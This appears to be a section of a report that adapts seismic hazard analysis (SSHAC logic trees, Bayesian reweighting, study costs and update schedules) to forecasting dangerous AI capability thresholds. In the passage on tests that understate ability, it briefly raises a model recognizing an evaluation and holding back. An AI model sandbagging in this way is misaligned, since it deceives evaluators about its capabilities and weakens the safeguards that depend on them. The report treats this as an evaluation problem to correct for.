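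The size of the two programs' error depends largely on how the inspectors' green, yellow and red building tags are converted into damage grades. The researchers' conversion puts 84 of the inspected buildings in the two worst grades. On that count, at least 3 percent of the town's buildings were damaged that badly, and both programs seem to have estimated far too little damage. The paper also gives a conversion based on expert judgment, which puts only 45 percent of the 74 red-tagged buildings in those grades. That makes about 33 buildings, the same as the higher of the two programs' estimates.

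The paper attributes the mismatches to factors outside the models, such as the earthquake's location. Published estimates of its depth ranged from 1 to 11.5 km, and the researchers chose among them partly by which best reproduced the observed intensity in the town. The damage comparison is therefore not fully independent of what happened there. The comparison also takes the earthquake as given, so it can't test the estimate of how often such earthquakes occur.

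Other tests cover longer periods or larger areas:

- Rood and colleagues used precariously balanced rocks, which strong shaking would have toppled, to set upper limits on past ground motion. As Trevlopoulos and colleagues note, this method can only lower a hazard estimate. Rood's group also proposed using the results to drop some branches of a logic tree and reweight the rest.
- Researchers at UCLA tested the idea that each fault zone produces a "characteristic" large earthquake at fairly regular intervals. At one site the test might take centuries, but Mulargia and colleagues report that ten years of data from all the world's subduction zones were enough. The model did no better than chance.
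- The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability compares forecasts with later earthquakes. Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza (2025), in *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting*, report that purely statistical models often beat models based on physics. Seismologists still don't agree on the minimum tests a forecast should pass, partly because a model that fails one test may be useful for something else.

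The UCLA result shows that a test can rule out one assumption without settling the final hazard. Mulargia and colleagues criticized a study of Japan's Nankai region for treating the characteristic model as still open to debate. *Comments on 'Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?'* (2018), a published reply, points out that the study was meant to see whether a reasonable hazard assessment could do without that model. An integration team can drop a refuted model and keep the rest of the logic tree.

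### Scoring the branches of an AI forecast

AI models reach or miss milestones every few months, so an AI team could test parts of its logic tree much sooner than seismologists can test theirs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how Bayesian updating can refine risk estimates as results arrive from benchmarks, security exercises and real incidents.

The six-path tree has three branches for the doubling time of AI's time horizon, and the best model starts at 20 hours. Suppose the team asks whether any model will reach 40 hours within five months. That is one doubling, so the median waits on the three branches are 8, 4 and 2 months. The formula used earlier for crossings then gives Pᵢ, the probability of reaching 40 hours in time on branch i. If a model does reach it, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

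new wᵢ = wᵢPᵢ / Σ wⱼPⱼ

If no model reaches it, the analyst uses 1 − Pᵢ instead.

| Doubling time | Old weight | Probability of 40 hours within five months | New weight if reached | New weight if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.20 | 6% | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 4 months | 0.50 | 77% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 2 months | 0.30 | 99.9% | 0.43 | 0.001 |

For the middle branch, 0.50 × 0.77 is 0.385. The products for all three branches add up to 0.70, so the middle branch's new weight is 0.385/0.70, or 0.55. The mean probability of a crossing within 12 months of the original forecast rises from 32 to 42 percent if a model reaches the milestone, and falls to 10 percent if none does. This calculation treats the remaining scatter in the milestone and in the crossing as independent.

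One result after five months therefore changes the forecast substantially, whereas 50 quiet years at a reactor site would barely change a hazard estimate. But the milestone tests only the growth rate. To test the required horizon, the team would need trials against human defenders.

#### When every branch is wrong

Bayes' rule can only move weight among the branches that the team included. Suppose a model reached 640 hours within the five months. The probability of this was about 1 percent under the fastest branch and practically zero under the other two, so the fastest branch would receive almost all the weight even though it had also predicted the result very poorly.

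Before updating, the team should therefore check how probable the result was under the whole tree. Here the probability is 0.3 percent, a strong sign that a branch is missing. The team should revise the tree, perhaps by adding a branch in which AI speeds up its own development. Experts who rely on the same few data sets are especially likely to omit the same possibility, as the Japanese forecasters' maximum magnitude suggests.

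#### When a test understates ability

An accelerometer records whatever shaking reaches it, but an AI test can understate what a model is able to do. The model might have done more with better tools, better instructions or a larger computing budget than the testers provided. It might also have recognized the test and held back. A model's failure to reach a milestone is therefore weaker evidence about its capabilities than success would be.

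The team can allow for missed detections in the update, so that one poorly run test doesn't nearly eliminate the fastest branch. Suppose testers have a 10 percent chance of failing to detect a 40-hour horizon that a model really has. If they report that no model reached the milestone, the weight on the 2-month branch falls to 0.08, compared with 0.001 without the allowance, and the mean crossing probability falls to 16 percent instead of 10.

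#### How many milestones are enough

A single milestone can shift the weights, but it can't show whether the team's probabilities are well calibrated. If a team keeps giving 70 percent to milestones that AI reaches only half the time, it would take about 35 independent milestones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error at the usual 5 percent significance level. AI milestones depend on each other, as seed questions do, so the real number would be higher. A team that updated separately on each benchmark would also count the same advance several times.

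### How AI differs from earthquakes

AI milestones come quickly because the field is changing, which also makes long-range forecasts harder. Plate movements change over about a million years, much longer than the hundreds or thousands of years between large earthquakes in active regions. Even Mulargia and colleagues accept that a 100,000-year catalog might show a nearly constant earthquake rate. AI progress has no comparable rate for forecasters to discover. It depends on investment, chips, research ideas and laws, any of which could change within a year. A branch that passed every test in 2026 might fail in 2028 because these conditions had changed. Old milestones should therefore count for less than recent ones, though the team would have to judge how fast to discount them.

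*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that engineers can specify and limit how a nuclear plant fails, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can list all the failures in advance. This is a serious problem for estimating total harm, but it matters less for a precise question about one threshold, where the team has to predict a single test result.

Unlike a seismic hazard map, a published AI forecast can also change the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a study gives a 60 percent chance that AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold by 2028, and a government responds with limits on training that cut the chance to 30 percent. If no crossing follows, people may call the forecast wrong even though it was sound when it was made. A forecast could also make a crossing more likely, if a developer reads that its rivals are about to succeed and speeds up its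 own work.

Whether a forecast undermines itself depends on how people use it. A forecast used only to decide when to build safeguards wouldn't, because building a safeguard sooner doesn't change what a model can do with its safeguards off. For broader uses, the team could forecast what will happen if current policies continue, but nobody could score that forecast directly if the policies changed.

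### Objections to the procedure itself

Most of these difficulties would affect any forecast of dangerous capabilities, whether it came from a lone researcher, a survey or a prediction market. They include tests that understate ability, an unstable trend, possibilities nobody has considered and readers who react to the forecast. These shared difficulties are reasons for wide ranges under any method and don't favor a simpler method over SSHAC.

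A SSHAC integration team produces one large forecast and may then disband, so it has little chance to build the track record that an individual forecaster can get by answering hundreds of short questions. The team should publish a list of milestones, with the probability of each one under each path, before any of the outcomes are known. Outsiders could then score the paths even after the team had disbanded.

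Workshops could also make the experts' forecasts more alike. Experts who question each other may correct mistakes, but weeks of discussion may also lead them all to accept the same wrong assumption, and the panel would see only that they agreed and had documented their reasons. If each expert made a separate forecast before the workshops, the team could measure how far the forecasts moved. If it later became clear whether a milestone had been met, the team could also check whether the discussion had made the forecasts more accurate.

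Because the process has official standing, readers may also take a favorable closure letter as proof of accuracy. A more direct check would be to have two integration teams work separately on the same question and evidence. Trevlopoulos and colleagues mention a partial precedent from 2013, in which three independent teams put the same ground-motion logic tree into software. This tested the calculation but not the judgment behind the weights. If two complete AI studies gave crossing probabilities of 25 and 65 percent, the result would depend too much on who took part. If they agreed, a developer could be more confident that another team would reach a similar answer, although both teams could still have omitted the same model.

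## Cost, duration and keeping the forecast current

Using two integration teams would roughly double the cost of a study, and sponsors rarely publish the cost of a study with one. The NRC ranks the four SSHAC levels by cost without giving figures, and places the largest increase between Levels 2 and 3. There appears to be no published budget for a complete SSHAC study, including the two in Switzerland. The nearest figures come from two Californian nuclear plants, and most of that money was for fieldwork.

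### What seismic work costs

In May 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Relief* (2012) allowed the owners of the San Onofre plant to charge customers for $64.0 million of seismic work:

| Activity | Budget |
|---|---|
| New research, such as marine surveys and GPS stations | $53.6 million |
| Ongoing program, including a board of experts | $4.4 million |
| Project management | $3.7 million |
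| Analysis for the plant itself | $2.3 million |

The last item covers the hazard curves, an update of the plant's risk model and a review of the lessons from Fukushima. Some of the experts' work is listed under other items, so the table doesn't isolate the cost of expert judgment. It shows that collecting data cost far more than analyzing it.

Fieldwork budgets can also grow quickly. The state first approved $16.73 million for surveys around the Diablo Canyon plant. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Seismic Studies Rebuttal Testimony* (2012) put the cost at $64.25 million, because the company had greatly enlarged the survey area after the Fukushima accident and after hearing from contractors, the state's review panel and the US Geological Survey. CalCoastNews' *Rate payers on the hook for PG&E's seismic study* (2012) reports that the state agreed to let customers pay. PG&E may have spent less, since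 it reports that the California Coastal Commission refused a permit for one of the offshore surveys.

An AI study would need less new data than a seismic study, because AISI, METR and the developers already run many of the relevant tests. Even a new test might be affordable. Suppose a study commissioned ten attacks on a staffed network, and each lasted 15.4 hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. Keeping four defenders on duty throughout would take a total of 77 eight-hour working days and cost about $116,000 at $1,500 a day. Computing would cost less than $2,000, at $168 a run. The study would also have to pay for building the network, and AISI spent five months building Zero Energy.

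### How long studies take

A Level 3 study normally takes more than two and a half years, according to *A streamlined approach for the seismic hazard assessment of a new nuclear power plant in the UK* by Aldama-Bustos, Tromans and colleagues. The Swiss Refinement Project, a Level 4 study, ran from 2008 to 2013. It involved 25 key experts from nine countries and produced a main report of more than 3,000 pages, along with 435 technical notes, according to the project's summary report (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013).

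The Swiss schedule slipped repeatedly. Kühni (2013), in *Neubestimmung der Erdbebengefährdung in der Schweiz*, reports that in 2005 the regulator expected a follow-up to PEGASOS by the end of 2007. The expected date then moved to 2011, then to the end of 2012, and then to the middle of 2013. Kühni, a critic of the plant operators, accuses them and the regulator of deliberate delay. The project's leaders explain that the ground-motion experts found fundamental limitations in the available models and had to develop new methods.

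The leaders' explanation is plausible, since they report that several other major hazard studies now use those methods. But Kühni is right that delay is harmful whatever the reason for it. Until after the Fukushima accident, the safety analyses that could force a Swiss plant to shut down still used hazard estimates from 1977.

### An illustrative budget for an AI study

The day counts and the daily rate below are assumptions.

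| Role | Level 3 (person-days) | Level 2 (person-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Integration team | 6 people × 60 = 360 | 3 people × 30 = 90 |
| Peer reviewers | 5 people × 20 = 100 | 2 people × 8 = 16 |
| Project manager | 110 | 30 |
| Analyst | 100 | 30 |
| Outside experts | 20 people × 3 = 60 | 15 interviews × 1 = 15 |
| Total | 730 | 181 |
| Cost at $1,500 a day | about $1.1 million | about $270,000 |

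These totals leave out travel, venues, new tests and legal work on confidentiality agreements. Six people are enough for only one Level 3 team. A separate team of five security specialists, each working the same 60 days, would add $450,000.

The budget includes payment for the outside experts because NRC has found that payment helps keep them involved until the team has documented their views. Recruiting them could be harder than paying them. Only nine of the 43 people approached for the ransomware study agreed to take part, and at that rate a sponsor would need to approach about 95 people to recruit 20.

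The calendar depends on how much of each week people can spare. If team members work two days a week, 60 days takes 30 weeks and 30 days takes 15. Both are best cases, since workshops have to wait for dates that suit everyone. The six-path tree gives the chance that AI will cross the threshold before the study is finished:

| Study | Duration | Mean probability of a crossing before it ends |
|---|---|---|
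| Level 2, two days a week | 15 weeks | 0.5% |
| Level 3, two days a week | 30 weeks | 11% |
| Level 3 at the usual seismic pace | 30 months | 78% |

On these invented numbers, a sponsor that copied the seismic timetable would probably receive its forecast after the event.

### Forecasts that age in months

The original committee wanted hazard results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence emerged, according to a passage Renault quotes. Stability matters to engineers because they can't redesign a reactor after every new earthquake. Renault sees a tension between this goal and regulations that require hazard studies to reflect the latest science, since new research can change the results.

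Significant new information about AI appears every few months. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon was out of date by early March. That summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem within the year, and that forecast was out of date by September.

A developer that reviews its safeguards every year needs a forecast that is current at each review, not one that stays the same for a decade. In its 2012 guidelines, the NRC expects a study to last longer because people can assess new data against its documented model and assumptions. An AI team could likewise keep the structure of its logic tree for a year or two while updating the numbers often.

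Some numbers will need updating sooner than others. The starting time horizon in the six-path tree will be out of date as soon as a company releases a better model. The weights on the doubling times should change as milestones pass. The horizon needed to beat a network defended by staff may change more slowly, though it could rise if the defenders start using AI.

### Faster studies

#### The Hinkley Point approach

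The owner of the planned Hinkley Point C nuclear plant in Britain had a tight schedule, and its regulator doesn't prescribe a method. The engineering firm CH2M, now Jacobs, designed a compromise that Aldama-Bustos and colleagues call an "enhanced Level 2" study. It met the Level 2 requirements and added several features of Level 3, including a larger team, independent reviewers from the start, and workshops that the regulator could observe. The team consulted eleven outside experts from Britain, continental Europe and the United States.

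CH2M saved time by letting people join workshops by video and by adjusting the roles as the project went on. It also merged resource and proponent experts into a single role, the "subject expert". However, two independent teams ran the hazard calculations, which was more demanding than usual.

The main sacrifice was open debate between rival experts. The study's workshops were for the project team and its reviewers, and subject experts could attend the presentations only if the reviewers invited them. Those who attended became temporary members of the review team, which could mean reviewing a model that relied on their own advice. Losing open debate would be a serious problem in an AI study, where proponents disagree about the growth rate itself. Merging the roles would also make it harder to tell when a METR researcher had moved from presenting measurements to arguing for a forecast.

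The approach also depended on local conditions. Hinkley Point already had nuclear plants, so the team inherited a large body of site data. A study of cyber capabilities could similarly start from AISI's results, but a study of biological weapons would have much less existing data to use. The evidence that the approach succeeded comes largely from the people who designed and carried it out. They report that it supported the plant's safety case, which is a good sign, but one successful project doesn't show that the approach matches Level 3 in general.

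#### An augmented Level 2 study

NRC's 2018 guidelines now allow something similar. A Level 2 team can add workshops, take on more members or have a reviewer observe its meetings. Suppose the Level 2 study in the budget adds a two-day workshop on rival models. The 15 outside experts, the team, the reviewers, the manager and the analyst make 22 people, so the workshop takes 44 person-days. One day of preparation for each outside expert brings the workshop's total to 59 person-days. The whole study then costs $360,000, about a third of the Level 3 price.

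This brings back the debate between proponents that the Hinkley Point approach left out. The sponsor still relies on three people to judge everything they hear, and on two reviewers to notice what those three miss. Three people might cover AI forecasting and network security adequately, but they would struggle if the study also had to cover chip supply or how governments respond to AI.

### Keeping the forecast current

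#### A standing panel

San Onofre's owners planned a board of industry experts and academics that would meet at least once a year, look for important new seismic information and recommend further research. An AI panel would have to meet more often. If three members of the original team, two reviewers and the analyst each worked three days a quarter, their work would take 72 person-days and cost $108,000 a year.

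| Plan | Cost over three years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One Level 3 study, never updated | $1.1 million | May be out of date within months |
| One Level 3 study with a standing panel | $1.4 million | People keep judging their own work |
| A new Level 2 study every year | $0.8 million | Small teams and no workshop between rivals |
| A new Level 3 study every year | $3.3 million | Needs the same scarce experts every year |

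The second plan looks like the best value for a sponsor that needs Level 3, since it keeps the forecast current for about $300,000 more than the first. But people who built a logic tree may be slow to see that it has failed, and reviewers who have worked with them for years may stop challenging them. To reduce both risks, the sponsor could replace one team member and one reviewer each year.

Membership also affects how fast a panel can work. California set up a review panel for Diablo Canyon, made up of state agencies and the local county. The California Public Utilities Commission wanted scientists who would discuss problems freely among themselves, but found the panel "cumbersome for prompt and efficient action". It declined to set up a similar panel for San Onofre and instead had one official coordinate the reviews. An AI panel should therefore consist of individual experts rather than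 delegates from each company and agency.

#### Preset triggers

Some changes shouldn't have to wait for a quarterly meeting. Before publishing the forecast, the team could write down which events will change it and how. These triggers are a proposal:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A milestone on the team's published list passes or its deadline expires | The analyst reweights the branches within a week |
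| METR or AISI revises its tasks or an earlier measurement | The analyst recalculates, and the panel decides whether to add a branch |
| A result occurs that the tree gave less than a 1 percent chance | The panel meets within two weeks to look for a missing branch |
| The mean crosses the probability at which the sponsor would act | The reviewers check the calculation, and the sponsor reconsiders its decision |

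With fixed rules, the team can't explain away an inconvenient result. In the earlier example, the result for a single milestone moved the 12-month forecast from 32 percent to either 42 or 10 percent, and the analyst could publish the new figure without consulting anyone.

Updating the forecast by formula is fast, but it leaves out expert judgment. If a model failed a test because the testers gave it poor tools, the formula would still count the failure as evidence of low capability, unless the team allowed for that in advance. A developer could also influence the forecast by delaying the release of a result. The panel should be able to overrule the formula if it publishes the formula's forecast next to its own and explains the difference.

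The last trigger in the table matters more than the size of a change. Renault's suggestion that a change of more than 20 percent is significant applies to ground shaking, and it transfers poorly to crossing probabilities. A developer that builds its safeguard whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent would reverse its decision if the probability fell from 11 to 9 percent, a relative change of less than 20 percent. A rise from 32 to 42 percent is a larger relative change but would not affect the decision.

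#### Replacing, revising or refining

Eventually, new weights won't be enough. US Department of Energy nuclear sites must review their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years. Idaho National Laboratory (2016) pointed out that the official standards agreed on general criteria but gave no detailed, step-by-step guidance. NRC's 2018 guidelines set out a procedure that begins with a Level 1 study using the latest information. The owner of the plant then compares it with the existing study on six points:

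1. Have the data, models or methods changed?
2. Do those changes alter the inputs to the hazard calculation?
3. Does the mean hazard change significantly?
4. Have the technical reasons behind the result changed, even if the result hasn't?
5. How does the new hazard compare with what the plant's design can withstand?
6. Would the resulting risk exceed the safety target?

The fourth point is easy to overlook. Suppose a team expected AI to need three doublings of its time horizon, each taking four months, and new evidence then suggests six doublings of two months each. The expected wait is still 12 months, even though both of the team's estimates have changed by a factor of two.

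After the comparison, the owner chooses one of these options. The AI examples are illustrations.

| Option | SSHAC level | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole study | 3 or 4 | AI takes over most AI research, and no branch fits the new pace |
| Revise one or more parts | 2 or 3 | A trial with human defenders changes the required horizon |
| Refine a general study for one site | 2 or 3 | A developer adapts a general forecast to its own models |
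| Correct a nontechnical error | None needed | The report misstates a date |
| Leave the study alone | None needed | New results fit the existing branches |

NRC concedes that it has "no explicit rules" for deciding which changes are significant. An AI sponsor could reduce arguments by agreeing on some rules in advance, as with the triggers. The standing panel described above would be large enough to do the initial Level 1 study.

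Replacing a study takes the longest of the three options, and the old forecast stays in use meanwhile. Revising one part is quicker, but the team can miss how the change affects the other parts, as the Swiss planners did when they treated a new earthquake catalog as a minor change. Refining a general forecast for each developer is cheap only while the general forecast remains sound, and any error in its growth rate would pass into every developer's version.

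### Whether a cheaper method would do

A survey would cost much less. If 200 experts spent two hours each and the organizers spent 60 days, it would take 110 person-days, or $165,000 at the same rate. Repeating it would cost less because the questions would already be written. In a forecasting tournament, participants can change their answers whenever news arrives, and organizers can score them as questions resolve. A simulated panel is cheaper still, and a sponsor could rerun it on the day a company releases a new model.

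Surveys, forecasting tournaments and simulated experts are all better suited to frequent updates than a Level 3 study. But a survey's organizers usually average the answers without having to justify the weights, tournament participants rarely see confidential evidence, and simulated experts have given ranges that were too narrow. A sponsor could sensibly use these methods to decide when to convene the standing panel, for example whenever the tournament forecast moves by ten percentage points.

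A Level 3 study costs about $820,000 more than a Level 2 study, which is small compared with the sums at stake in the decisions it might inform. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard against a $500 million loss is worth building when the crossing probability exceeds 10 percent. A developer that waits when the true probability is 14 percent gives up an expected gain of $20 million, and one that builds when it is 6 percent takes an expected loss of the same size. The Level 3 study would therefore be worth the extra money if it had more than about a 4 percent chance of preventing one of these mistakes.

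Delaying the safeguard until the study is finished could cost far more than the study itself. The Level 3 study in the budget takes at least 15 weeks longer than the Level 2 study. With a crossing probability of 32 percent, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $160 million a year, so a 15-week delay costs about $46 million if the loss accrues evenly.

A developer should therefore begin with a survey or a Level 2 study and start building if the resulting forecast is far above its threshold. Level 3 is worth the wait mainly when the cheaper forecast is close to the threshold or when a regulator requires it.

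Sharing a study would make Level 3 more affordable. The Idaho National Laboratory (2019) plan for a Level 3 hazard study covers the laboratory's whole site. Five AI developers that split the $1.1 million would pay about $220,000 each, less than each would spend on its own Level 2 study. They would first have to agree on the exact question and on what evidence each would share with the team.
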